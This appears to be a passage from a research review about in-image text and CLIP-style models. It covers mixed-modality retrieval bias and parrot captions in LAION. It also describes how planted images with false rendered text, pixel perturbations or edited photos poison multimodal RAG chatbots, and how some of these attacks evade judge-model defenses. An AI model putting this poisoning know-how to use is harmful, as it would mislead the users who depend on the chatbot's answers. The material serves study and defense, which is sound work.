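They also tested two DINO models, which learn from images without captions. Writing the titles on the photos changed their accuracy by at most about 2 points, and sometimes lowered it. If the titles had helped only by making matching photos look more alike, the DINO models should have improved too. The difference suggests the benefit depends on what a model learned from captions.

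These experiments compared photos with photos, so they don't directly measure what happens when a shopper types a query. In a more relevant example from Jenq and Shen, writing the title on a photo of Nike sneakers raised its CLIP score with that title from 0.133 to 0.154. In a crowded product category, an increase of about 0.02 could move a photo up many places in the search results.

### What a dishonest seller could gain

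A seller can also print a popular brand's name on a photo of some other shoe without the platform's help. If the platform ranks photos by CLIP score, the listing should rise in searches for that brand. Jenq and Shen did not test false titles, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The seller could find out by changing the lettering and checking the listing's position each time.

Visible lettering carries some risk for the seller because shoppers and moderators can see it too. Smaller lettering would be harder to notice but would probably also have less effect. Jenq and Shen found differences of up to 15 points between small and large lettering with SigLIP when the system used only the photo.

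A platform that adopted their method would remove this risk. The seller would only have to enter a false title, and the platform would write it on the copy it embeds while shoppers saw a clean photo. The platform would also lose some independent evidence about whether the title is true, because the embedding would partly reflect the seller's words rather than just the photo.

Misleading text in images can do more harm when a chatbot uses image search results to answer questions, because an attacker can plant images to change its answers.

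### When plain text outranks a picture of text

Written words help an image rank above other images, but many collections also contain plain text documents, which can rank above the image. CLIP's text embeddings cluster in one region and its image embeddings in another, a separation researchers call the modality gap. A typed query is text, so it tends to score higher with other texts than with images, regardless of their subject.

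Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, isolated this effect by turning text documents into screenshots with exactly the same content. CLIP's NDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are the most relevant documents in the best order, was 0.22 when all the documents were text and 0.36 when all were screenshots. It was only 0.02 when 99% were screenshots, because the few remaining text documents took the top places even when they were irrelevant.

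The last figure is higher than the first, so CLIP matched queries with pictures of these documents better than with the documents themselves. This is because CLIP's training loss contains only scores between an image and a text, so it doesn't teach the model to rank texts for a text query or put text-to-text scores on the same scale as image-to-text scores. The gap is mostly harmless in a collection of only images because it lowers all the scores by about the same amount.

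To check their explanation, Li and colleagues gave every screenshot a score of zero and left the text documents' scores alone. As the share of screenshots rose, performance followed nearly the same curve as before. To fix the problem, they subtracted the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding, which brought the two clusters together. Performance then stayed much steadier as the mixture changed.

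More recent models have the same problem. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, merged six collections of charts, slides and other document images and replaced some images with written descriptions or with an image and a summary. The score of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from an average of 0.48 on the separate image collections to 0.09 on the mixture. Subtracting the averages raised the score to 0.36. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer and much larger model with a different design, fell from 0.83 to 0.47.

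These drops overstate the bias somewhat. The merged collection was larger than any of the originals, which makes every search harder, and a description does not contain exactly the same information as the image it replaces. Sun and colleagues avoided both problems in another experiment, where they added either irrelevant texts or the same number of irrelevant images to an image collection. The texts reduced search performance far more than the images did.

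When a company archive holds both text files and screenshots, the simplest precaution is to rank them in separate lists. Otherwise an unrelated memo could rank above the screenshot that contains the answer.

### Few measurements from ordinary photo collections

There is little direct evidence of how often written query words spoil image searches in practice. PicCollage published examples without counts, and Materzyńska and colleagues added the words to their images themselves. Researchers could test this by searching an ordinary photo library for common objects and counting the top results that contain the object's name but not the object. Repeating the searches with the words painted over would show how far the lettering had raised each image in the rankings.

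Research on search failures has concentrated on causes other than text in the images. In *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026) studied three collections of historical photographs to see whether failures depend on the kind of thing a search term names and how specific the term is. They did not ask about lettering in the photographs.

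Immich users have complained about the opposite problem. In the discussion *Add OCR*, one user with a large meme collection had trouble finding memes by the words in them. Such complaints fit CLIP's poor results on dense or small text, and they show that many people want photo search to find text in images. Immich added a separate text search in October 2025, which web users can select with a button marked "Text", according to Linuxiac's *Immich 2.2 Released with OCR Search, Faster Web Layouts*. This is a better way to search for words, but it does not change the CLIP scores used in the ordinary search, where "cat" can still bring up the poster.

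## Images of text planted in retrieval-augmented generation

Some chatbots search a collection of images before answering a question. A retriever picks the images that best match the question, and a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, uses them to write an answer. This is called multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, or multimodal RAG. In visual document RAG, the images are screenshots of document pages, which preserve the charts, tables and layout that plain text extraction loses.

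Users of an ordinary image search can see a misleading picture and skip it, but users of multimodal RAG may see only the chatbot's answer. Someone who can add one image to the collection may therefore be able to change what the chatbot tells other users. They could be an employee with access to company documents, or an outsider who posts the image on a public website that the system copies.

### Two conditions for a poisoned image

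Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, set out two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the retriever returns the planted image for the targeted question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it has that image as input. For a question $q$, a collection $K$, a planted image $I'$ and a false answer $a'$, the conditions are

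$$I' \in R_k(q,\,K\cup\{I'\}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad G\big(q,\,R_k(q,\,K\cup\{I'\})\big)\approx a'$$

where $R_k$ returns the $k$ images with the highest scores and $G$ is the answering model. An attack can easily meet one condition and fail the other. If the retriever returns the planted image for 70% of the targeted questions and the model then gives the false answer in 70% of those cases, the attack succeeds for only 49% of the questions.

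Text rendered in the image can meet both conditions. Suppose employees ask a chatbot how long the warranty on a certain pump lasts, and someone plants a page that gives the wrong number of years. The question's words appear on the page and raise its rank, just as the word "cat" raises a poster's rank. The answering model then reads the wrong number. The attacker doesn't need access to either model, and the page doesn't have to look odd, because an accurate page about the warranty would use nearly the same words.

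### Generated pages against two document collections

Shereen and colleagues planted a single image in each of two collections. One has 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence, and the other has 1,538 pages and 52 questions about restaurant companies' sustainability reports. The retrievers were OpenAI's large CLIP model and two newer models suited to document search, ColPali and GME. Three small vision-language models wrote the answers.

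In the variant that uses rendered text, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash generated an image meant to be retrieved for a particular question and to produce a particular false answer. The gradient-based variant starts from an irrelevant page and adjusts its pixels to make it more likely to be retrieved and to produce the false answer. Each pixel changes by at most 8/255 of its range, so the page looks almost the same, but the attacker needs the parameters of both the retrieval model and the answering model.

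The table shows results for one targeted question in the first collection, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the answering model. The percentages are averages over five runs, so each run accounts for 20 percentage points.

| Planted image | Retriever | Ranked first | In the top five | Similarity to false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page by Gemini | CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.41 |
| Page by Gemini | ColPali | 60% | 100% | 0.40 |
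| Page by Gemini | GME | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Page by GPT-5 | CLIP | 40% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Page by GPT-5 | ColPali | 20% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Page by GPT-5 | GME | 40% | 40% | 0.63 |
| Gradient-based | CLIP | 100% | 100% | 0.89 |
| Gradient-based | ColPali | 40% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Gradient-based | GME | 60% | 100% | 1.00 |

The last column measures how similar the model's answer is to the attacker's, with 1 meaning the two match word for word. It is not a success rate. Attacks that had no effect still averaged about 0.46, because two different answers to the same question have a lot in common. For this measurement, the researchers gave the model the planted page as its only image, whether or not the retriever had found it.

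Gemini's pages therefore did well on retrieval but seem to have barely changed the answers, while GPT-5's pages changed the answers more but often failed to rank high. Some pages succeeded at both steps, which the averages don't show. For example, GME ranked one GPT-5 page first, and SmolVLM, another of the answering models, then gave an answer with a similarity of 0.87 to the false one. The table covers only one question and five runs, so it supports the claim that such pages can work but is a poor guide to how often they would.

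CLIP's weakness on pages full of text may have made it easy to attack. Without any attack, it ranked the right page first for 21% of the questions in a test sample, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. If CLIP can't read the small print on the genuine pages, a planted page with a few large words can easily outrank them.

Rendered text has one clear advantage over pixel changes for an attacker who doesn't know which models the system uses, because it works on any retriever that has learned to recognize text in images. Gradient-based images made for one pair of models never reached the top five when both models in the target system were different. However, Shereen and colleagues gave the image generators some help by naming the document collection, a retriever and an answering model in their published instructions.

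### One page for many questions

The generated pages did worse when they had to target several questions. With two unrelated questions, each with its own false answer, the pages ranked first 48% of the time, and the system's answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to the false answers. With five related questions, the pages ranked first 1% of the time and had no effect on the system's answers.

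The number of questions may not explain all of that drop, because the attacker's goal also differed. For the five questions, the attacker wanted the model to refuse to reply, and for the two questions, to repeat false facts. A model may repeat a false statement from a page but not follow an instruction on a page to refuse.

In the universal setting, a single image has to be retrieved for every possible question and make the model refuse to answer. The generated pages never reached the top five for any retriever. This is expected of rendered text, because words that match one question do not match most others.

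The gradient-based image, by contrast, ranked first for 90% to 98% of questions when CLIP was the retriever. The modality gap may explain this, because an image moved into CLIP's cluster of text embeddings is close to nearly all the questions. Shereen and colleagues found little sign of the gap in ColPali or GME, and neither model ever ranked the universal image first on this collection. ColPali also scores pages differently, by adding up the page's best match for each piece of the question, so a page has to match many pieces to score high. When the researchers replaced the best match with an average, the universal image ranked first for 25% of questions.

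### What the rendered words contribute

Shereen and colleagues attribute the partial success of the generated pages to their text. This is plausible but untested, because they did not repeat the attack with the words removed, with only the question's words, or with only the false statement. The pages may also contain pictures and layout that affect the score. Other studies separate some of the possible causes, but none isolates the effect of rendered words on both retrieval and answering.

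Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, attacked systems that store each image with a text description and accept questions that include a photo. They put the false statement in the description rather than in the image. For each of 50 questions, they added five image-text pairs to a collection of 481,782 pairs, and the system retrieved three pairs for each question. When the planted image was a copy of the photo in the question, eight vision-language models gave the false answer 98% of the time on average.

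A less obvious version paired the false description with a generated picture that suited it. The description repeated the question, and the picture contained pixel noise to raise its score. These planted pairs took 97% of the top three places, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the false answer for 94% of the questions. Without the repeated question, the pairs took 42% of the places and the false answers fell to 32%. With the repeated question but without the noise, the figures were 31% and 28%. Neither the repeated question nor the noise alone was enough to fill most of the top three places. The repeated question was in the description, which the text encoder read, so the experiment doesn't measure what the same words would do inside the picture.

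Pixel noise can also meet the retrieval condition without any words. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered a single image so that it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 caption queries. The unaltered image that most often ranked first did so for only 102. They studied retrieval alone, so the result doesn't show whether a model would base an answer on such an image.

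In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) gave models text passages and an image for 110 factual questions, and altered the passages, the image or both. One of their seven image alterations added a false claim to the picture as visible text. With GPT-4o mini, false passages lowered the score for factual support from 0.904 to 0.479 on a scale from 0 to 1. Altered images with correct passages left the score almost unchanged, at an average of 0.908 over the seven alterations.

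The correct passages usually supplied the answer already, so that average does not show that false text in images is harmless. In the tests by Shereen and colleagues, by contrast, the planted page was the model's only source. Eletter and colleagues also do not report the result for rendered text with correct passages separately. With false passages, adding a false claim to the image did no further damage, and the score was 0.507. The effect of a written claim in an image probably depends on whether the model has another source that contradicts it.

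A cleaner experiment would leave out pixel noise and a description, and compare four versions of the same page: one with the question's words, one with the false statement, one with both and one with neither. The researchers would record the page's rank and the answer for each version.

### Changing what the picture shows

Attackers can plant false information without written words. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, edited photographs to support false answers. In one example, they changed the red gutter pipes on an English pub to black. The rest of the picture stayed the same, so the image still matched questions about the pub.

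They planted 1,260 such images in collections of 30,000 photographs and tested six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some retrieval systems compared the question directly with the images, using CLIP, SigLIP or a newer retriever. Others wrote a caption for each image and searched the captions. The full attack, including retrieval, succeeded for 40% to 65% of the questions, depending on the collection, the retrieval system and the answering model. CLIP ranked the planted image first for 67% of the questions in one collection and 71% in the other.

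The set-up makes these rates higher than an attacker should expect. An automatic check had already discarded about a quarter of the edited images because they did not clearly support the false answer. The collections also consisted of general photographs from MS-COCO and Flickr30k, so a planted image rarely had to outrank a genuine picture of the same subject.

Some of the image edits in Vis-Poison change words or numbers already in the scene, such as the name on a street sign. They account for about 8% of the edited images in the full data set and one ninth of those in the test. When the model received the planted image directly, these text edits produced the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 87% for color changes and 54% for layout changes. Without the text edits, the average is still about 69%, so the attack hardly depends on them.

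An operator who removes or checks only written words would miss most of these edits. Liang and colleagues tried checking a caption of each image for malicious instructions and false claims, which blocked 23% of a sample. An image-forgery detector blocked 4%. Captions often mention the building but not the color of its pipes, and the model may look at the pipes only when the question is about them.

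Even on questions that a model could answer correctly without any image, the edited image led it to give the false answer in 62% of cases.

### Defenses for image collections

Shereen and colleagues tested three common defenses, but only against the gradient-based images, so their results do not carry over directly to rendered text.

The simplest defense is to retrieve more images. With CLIP as the retriever, retrieving five images instead of one reduced the output's similarity to the attacker's answer from 1.00 to about zero, which in this test meant the attack had no effect. An attacker who prepared the image for five retrieved pages raised the similarity to 0.57, though the same preparation failed with ColPali and GME. More pages could help against a false written statement if one of them contradicts it. In Vis-Poison's test, retrieving three images instead of one lowered the rate of false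 answers only from 71% to 63%, perhaps because the other photographs contained little information relevant to the question.

A second model can judge whether the retrieved image is relevant, whether the answer agrees with it and whether the answer addresses the question. Two of the three judges approved at most 3% of the attacked results on each check. When the attacker trained the image to fool a particular judge, approval rose to between 79% and 100%, but the image did not fool the other judges, so keeping the choice of judge secret gives an operator some protection. These gradient-based images are easy to reject because they began as irrelevant pages. A planted page of rendered text about the pump warranty is relevant to the question, however, and an answer that repeats its false number agrees with the page, so the attack would probably pass all three checks without being trained to fool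 the judge.

Rewording the question before the search made little difference with CLIP and GME, but with ColPali it cut the planted image's chance of ranking first from 60% to 20%. Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that rewording reduced false answers from 94% to 74% in one collection for their pairs with pixel noise. They found almost no effect on the pairs that copied the question's photo. A page with rendered text should also still be retrieved after most rewordings, because the new question has the same subject, but nobody in these studies tested that.

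Other defenses remove the noise or make the retriever less sensitive to it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues used an image-cleaning model that cut the success rate of the noisy pairs by 66 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70%. It took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, added a small set of trained vectors to each layer of a CLIP-type retriever. The chance that a noisy Poisoned-MRAG pair ranked first fell from 100% to 18%, and false answers fell from 60% to 12%. They did not test the defense against rendered text. They trained the retriever to resist tiny pixel changes, whereas large readable letters are a normal part of the images it has to match.

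Deleting exact duplicates takes much less computation and removes the extra copies when an attacker plants the same image several times. In the Poisoned-MRAG test, it left one of the five planted image-text pairs for each question. The retriever still returned that pair, and the model gave the false answer for 54% of the questions in one collection and 78% in the other.

For rendered text, an operator could run text recognition on every new image and check the words as it would any other document. This might catch false claims about public facts, but a fact-checker can't look up an internal warranty period. Masking the text would remove the information users are searching for.

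Comparing sources can help when several of them cover the same fact. Eletter and colleagues had a model write one answer from memory, one from the text passages and one from the passages and image together, and then choose between them. This raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.82, mostly because the model fell back on memory when the passages looked unreliable. When choosing, the model saw only the image's title, caption and source, so false words in the image could affect the choice only through the answer written using the image.

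Shereen and colleagues suggest that a majority vote over answers from separate pages would easily expose a single planted image, but would make the system slower and somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions. In their collection about artificial intelligence, however, each question has exactly one relevant page. The other retrieved pages would provide no answer, so at most one answer would compete with the planted one. For facts that appear in only one document, it matters more who can add pages and whether the chatbot shows users which page its answer came from.

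## Why CLIP-score filtering keeps images that spell out their captions

Builders of training data gather captioned images from the web and keep the pairs with high CLIP scores. Pictures that spell out their own captions tend to score high, so they can end up in the data without anyone deliberately planting them. The best-documented example is LAION, a family of public data sets from an organization of the same name.

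### How LAION was built

For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt text. Alt text is a description in a page's code that stands in for an image when the image can't be shown. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index images. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out that many site owners write alt text to attract search traffic rather than to describe the image. For a picture of a book or a poster, the alt text is often just the title, which also appears in the picture.

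The builders downloaded the images and dropped very short texts, very small files and duplicates. They then scored every remaining pair with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and removed English pairs below 0.28. For other languages they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a cutoff of 0.26. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. The 2.32 billion English pairs make up LAION-2B. *LAION-400M* (2021), an earlier and smaller release, used a cutoff of 0.3, which its builders chose after looking at examples.

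Raw web data needs some filter of this kind because some captions don't describe their images. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing filtering methods, gives the example of a bicycle with the caption "IMG_2187.jpg". *T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports results for models trained on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. The model trained without filtering labeled 17.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy rose to 27.3% with the same amount of training on only the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score.

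The CLIP score measures how well an image and its caption match, whatever the reason. *HYPE* (2024) describes a website screenshot captioned with a web address. The two match well, but neither contains much that a model could learn from. Scores can also mislead for reasons other than in-image text. According to *Sieve* (2023), CLIP sometimes gives a high score because the caption fits the place or period of a picture rather than its content. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that a data set filtered with CLIP takes on CLIP's flaws and biases.

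### Counting the words in two billion images

Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on 1.985 billion LAION-2B images and found text in 54.6% of them. They then measured how much of each caption also appeared in its image. If $C$ is the set of distinct words in the caption and $T$ the set of distinct words recognized in the image, the caption overlap rate is

$$r = \frac{|C \cap T|}{|C|}$$

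A caption with $r$ above zero is a parrot caption. Lin and colleagues describe the rate as an intersection-over-union, which would divide by the number of distinct words in the caption and image combined, but their published algorithm divides by the number of words in the caption alone. One of their examples is a mug with the slogan "Best Sheep Trainer Alive". Its caption repeats the slogan and adds "Frosted Glass Mug", so four of the seven caption words appear in the image and the rate is 57%. If the image also contained three unrelated words, the rate would still be 57%, but the intersection-over-union would fall to 40%.

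The rate averaged 15.4% over all images, counting those without text as zero, and 28.2% over images with text. Recognition software often misspells words, so Lin and colleagues also counted near matches, which raised the averages to 30.5% and 55.8%. Near matching can also pair different words that look alike, so the true rate probably lies between the exact-match and near-match figures.

About 664 million images, or 33% of all images and 61% of those with text, contain at least one exact word from their captions. The paper's introduction puts the share of captions with a matching word above 90%, which these counts do not support. The 33% and 61% figures also include trivial matches, because the algorithm gives "of" the same weight as "sheep".

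Maini and colleagues avoided that problem by judging 500 random LAION pairs by eye. In 46.7% of the pairs, the picture matched the caption and contained no text. Another 9.8% had a matching picture with unrelated text, such as a website's name. In 19.1%, both the picture and its text matched the caption. In 20.7%, only the text matched, as with many book covers, and the remaining 3.7% did not match at all. The text therefore matched in about 40% of pairs, which is reasonably close to the 33% that Lin and colleagues found with software, though a sample of 500 can be off by a few points. The hand count also distinguishes images in which only the text matches from those like the wine bottle with "vintage" on its label, which can still teach a model what wine bottles look like.

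### Painting out the text

These counts show that the images contain text, but not that the text raises their scores. Lin and colleagues tested whether it does by painting over the text with colors from the surrounding pixels and scoring the altered images against the original captions. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the same model LAION's builders had used as a filter.

| Images | Mean CLIP score |
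|---|---|
| No text found | 0.322 |
| Text found, image unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Random areas painted out instead | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Random areas of that kind painted out instead | 0.334 |

Painting out all the text lowered the mean CLIP score by 0.038. Some of that drop could come from damage to the picture rather than the loss of text, because the paint hides part of the object and leaves smears that CLIP rarely saw in training. As a random control, Lin and colleagues used the outlines of text from other images to choose which areas to paint over. This lowered the mean by only 0.010, leaving about 0.029 of the drop that general damage does not explain.

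The random-patch control also accounts for the way pairs were selected. LAION-2B includes only pairs that scored at least 0.28, so some of them scored high partly by luck, and almost any change to their images would lower the average. Changing random patches should produce this effect too, and it was evidently small.

Random patches are an imperfect comparison because real lettering often sits on the main object, such as the label of a bottle, whereas a random patch may land on empty background. The comparison for words shared with the caption is more convincing on this point. Those words cover less of the image, and removing them lowered the score by 0.037, nearly as much as removing all the text. Random patches of the same kind lowered it by only 0.002. The words that repeat the caption therefore account for most of the effect.

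Maini and colleagues saw the same pattern in their hand-sorted pairs. When they masked the text, scores fell sharply for images that matched their captions only through text and hardly changed for images that matched only through the picture. The second group had no text to mask, so its steady scores show only that the text detector rarely covered anything else.

### Pairs near the cutoff

With all text painted out, the average image still scored 0.297, above the cutoff of 0.28, so a typical pair with text would have entered LAION-2B anyway. For pairs closer to the cutoff, the text determines whether they pass.

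Let $v$ be a pair's score without the text and $d$ the amount the text adds. The pair gets in because of its text when

$$0.28 - d \;\le\; v \;<\; 0.28$$

If $d$ is 0.029, the text lifts every pair with a text-free score between 0.251 and 0.28 to the 0.28 cutoff or above. A pair that scores 0.30 with its text would score 0.271 without it and fail. There are probably many such pairs, because a filter that rejects nine pairs in ten has its cutoff in the upper tail of the distribution, where far more pairs score just below the cutoff than just above it.

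The amount that text adds to the score also varies widely around the average. Lin and colleagues drew sets of 3 million pairs according to how far the score fell when they removed all the text. The last column below is the difference between the other two.

| Fall in score without text | Mean score with text | Mean score without text |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises instead | 0.319 | above 0.319 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.351 | at most 0.251 |
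| At least 0.2 | 0.360 | at most 0.160 |
| At least 0.3 | 0.376 | at most 0.076 |

LAION-2B thus contains at least 3 million pairs whose CLIP score drops by 0.3 or more when the text is removed from the image. Without the text, their average score is far below the cutoff, and almost none of them would have passed the filter. A filter can wrongly reject pairs like those in the first row, where the text is a distraction, but LAION-2B contains only the ones that passed.

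The middle column suggests that a stricter cutoff would make the problem worse, because the pairs that depend most on text have the highest scores. Part of this trend comes from the method itself, since a higher starting score can fall further. But training results also suggest that stricter filtering can hurt. When Maini and colleagues kept only the higher-scoring half of several LAION samples, ImageNet accuracy fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to about one percentage point. Other ways of discarding half the data raised accuracy, so having fewer pairs does not explain the drop. Filtering by CLIP score had helped a great deal on DataComp's unfiltered pool, where it could remove many mismatched captions. LAION had already been filtered this way, and a second cut has few mismatched captions left to remove and can favor text over useful pictures.

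### Comparison with CC12M and MMC4

Lin and colleagues applied the same text recognition to two other collections, CC12M and MMC4. CC12M contains captioned web images selected by fixed rules, without CLIP. MMC4 contains web documents with images placed among the paragraphs, and CLIP was used to match each image to a passage.

| | LAION-2B | CC12M | MMC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images profiled | 1,985 million | 9.2 million | 527 million |
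| Images with text | 54.6% | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Caption overlap rate, exact | 15.4% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Caption overlap rate, with near matches | 30.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |

MMC4 is of little help in judging the filter. Its passages are much longer than captions, so the same number of shared words produces a lower rate. The figures reported for it are also inconsistent. The rate is given as 15.7% for images with text and 2.9% overall, but if half of all images have text, the overall rate should be near 8%.

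CC12M's share of images with text is about two-thirds of LAION-2B's, and its exact overlap rate is well under half. Painting out all text lowered CC12M's mean CLIP score from 0.302 to 0.291. If scores for the 63% of images without text stayed the same, the images with text lost about 0.029 on average, compared with 0.038 in LAION-2B, before any correction for damage to the picture. Text therefore raises CLIP scores in CC12M too, but by somewhat less than in LAION-2B.

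### Did the filter cause the difference?

Lin and colleagues conclude that CLIP filtering leaves data sets biased toward images dominated by text. The comparison with CC12M is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the two collections differ in more than the use of CLIP. CC12M's caption rules may have removed titles and slogans that LAION's builders would have kept, and the two teams started from different sets of web pages.

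Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, found text in about 40% of a third collection, Apple's 1.1 billion training images, most of which came from the web. They used different detection software, so the figure is only roughly comparable. If between 37% and 40% of images had text before LAION's filter and 54.6% had it afterward, images with text must have passed between 1.8 and 2 times as often as images without it.

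A modest boost in scores could produce such a ratio. If, for illustration, scores in the unfiltered pool follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 7% of images without text pass, then adding 0.02 to the score of every image with text would raise their pass rate to about 14%. In CC12M, the text added roughly 0.029, or about 0.02 after subtracting the 0.01 measured in LAION for damage to the picture. The filter could account for the whole difference, but this calculation can't show that it did.

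A direct test would measure text in one pool before and after filtering. DataComp's pool, CommonPool, is well suited to this because it is public and comes with CLIP embeddings for every pair. Hong and colleagues compared it before and after filtering, but they looked at demographic groups, languages and websites rather than in-image text. They took 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30% by score, which put the cutoff at 0.243 for ViT-L/14. (With ViT-B/32, the same share corresponds to 0.281, so a cutoff chosen for one CLIP model does not carry over to another.)

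Some of Hong and colleagues' results are consistent with CLIP giving higher scores to images that contain text. Stock-photo sites, where many images carry watermarks, had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace with many images of worksheets, was also among the 20 sites with the highest pass rates. But stock-photo sites may also write accurate captions, and the study did not separate the two explanations. An English-language site could also have a high pass rate without any text in its images, because the model was trained on English. English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole pool.

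In SCAM's sticky-note results, the CommonPool models trained on CLIP-filtered pairs were easier to mislead than those trained on the unfiltered pool. This is indirect evidence that filtering raised the share of parrot captions.

However, the unfiltered web already contains many images that spell out their captions. Lin and colleagues used models trained on different data to score pictures of single words against the same words as text. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs averaged 0.338, slightly above the 0.317 of OpenAI's CLIP. Scores from different models are not strictly comparable, but the DataComp model clearly learned to match written words from data that had not been filtered with CLIP.

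The filter may, however, discard many images that contain digits. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023) suspected this in *The Devil is in the Details* after noticing that models trained on CLIP-filtered DataComp pairs were poor at recognizing digits. When they added 1.6 million images with digits back to their own selection, accuracy on two digit-recognition tests rose from 12% to 30%. But they had made that selection with a version of the score designed to ignore text, so the result does not confirm their suspicion about the ordinary score. The suspicion is consistent with OpenAI's early tests, in which CLIP read rendered words much better than house numbers.

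The missing measurement would take few resources compared with training a model. Researchers could run text recognition on a random sample of CommonPool and compare the pass rates of four groups: images without text, images with unrelated text, images whose text and picture both match the caption, and images where only the text matches. Repeating this at several cutoffs would show whether the last group makes up a growing share of the images kept as filtering gets stricter. There is good reason to think that CLIP filtering increases the share of parrot captions, but no one has reliably measured by how much.

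### Filters in use since 2025

CLIP-score filtering remains common. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) calls filtering with a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's CLIP a popular method. Many groups also use it indirectly by training on LAION. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), LAION is the most common choice for teams that reproduce or extend CLIP, since OpenAI never released CLIP's training data.

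New collections can inherit the filter in the same way. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) draws its images from Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B released after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in the original. Later cleaning can remove images dominated by text but can't restore the images that CLIP rejected.

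*Remote Sensing Semantic Segmentation Quality Assessment based on Vision Language Model* (2025) adapts CLIP to aerial and satellite images using 1.5 million good captions, then scores 8.5 million rougher captions with the adapted model to find the ones that need improving. Parrot captions are probably a minor concern there, since such images seldom contain readable words.

On DataComp, the plain CLIP score is still hard to beat with simple methods. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested a filter that estimates how informative a caption is, but it did not outperform the CLIP score on the smallest pool. More elaborate methods do much better. *Filter Like You Test* (Shechter and Carmon, 2025) trained a model to combine the scores of several filters according to how useful each pair is for later tasks. Together with a strategy for repeating the best pairs, this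 method reached 40.1% on ImageNet with the pool of 128 million pairs, compared with 27.3% for the CLIP score alone.

Replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a stronger model is a less certain improvement. Schuhmann and colleagues expected a larger CLIP model to produce cleaner data than ViT-B/32 had, but Yu and colleagues found that a model much better than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at ordinary tasks filtered no better. The filter's training data may matter more. *HyperCLIP* (2024) uses pairs selected by a data filtering network, a CLIP model trained on cleaner data for filtering. That network's training data included 357 million pairs that people had checked. However, checking for a correct match does not by itself remove parrot captions, because a book cover does match a caption that gives its title.

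The 2026 self-filtering method trains a CLIP model over several rounds, using the model itself to choose the training data for the next round. This avoids carrying over the biases of OpenAI's CLIP, but if the first round's data contains many parrot captions, the new model could learn to score in-image text highly and then select more of it.

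## What text-heavy training data does to the models trained on it

Many images that spell out their captions pass CLIP-score filtering and end up in training data. To see how such images affect a model, Lin and colleagues drew equal-sized subsets of LAION-2B that differed in the amount or kind of in-image text. They trained two new CLIP models on each subset, one with a ViT-B image encoder and one with a ResNet-50, and tested the models on 38 labeling and retrieval tasks.

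### Images with text and images without it

The first comparison sorts images only by whether they contain text. The table gives results for the ViT-B models.

| Training images | ImageNet, 3 million pairs | ImageNet, 12 million pairs | Average of 38 tasks, 12 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 16.2% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| Random sample | 13.1% | 31.4% | 35.1% |
| Only with text | 5.2% | 12.9% | 22.5% |

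A model trained on 12 million image-caption pairs with text in the images scored lower on ImageNet than one trained on 3 million pairs without it. The random sample, in which more than half of the images contain text, is closer to normal practice because nobody trains a general-purpose model only on images with text. The model trained on the random sample scored 5.6 points lower on ImageNet than the one trained on the text-free sample, and about one point lower across all 38 tasks.

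The lettering may not cause the whole difference. Removing images with text also removes book covers, posters and slides, so a larger share of the remaining images are ordinary object photographs like those in ImageNet's test set.

### Captions that repeat the text

Lin and colleagues then took only images with text and sorted them by caption overlap rate, the share of a caption's words that also appear in the image. When trained on 3 million pairs with zero overlap, the ViT-B model labeled 13.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy was 2.9% when the training pairs had a rate of at least 0.3, and 1.3% when every caption word appeared in the image. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

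The zero-overlap model did as well as the one trained on a random sample, even though all its training images contained text. Text that the caption doesn't repeat therefore seems to do little harm. This fits CLIP's loss, which trains the model to match images with their captions, so reading the text in an image helps mainly when the caption repeats it.

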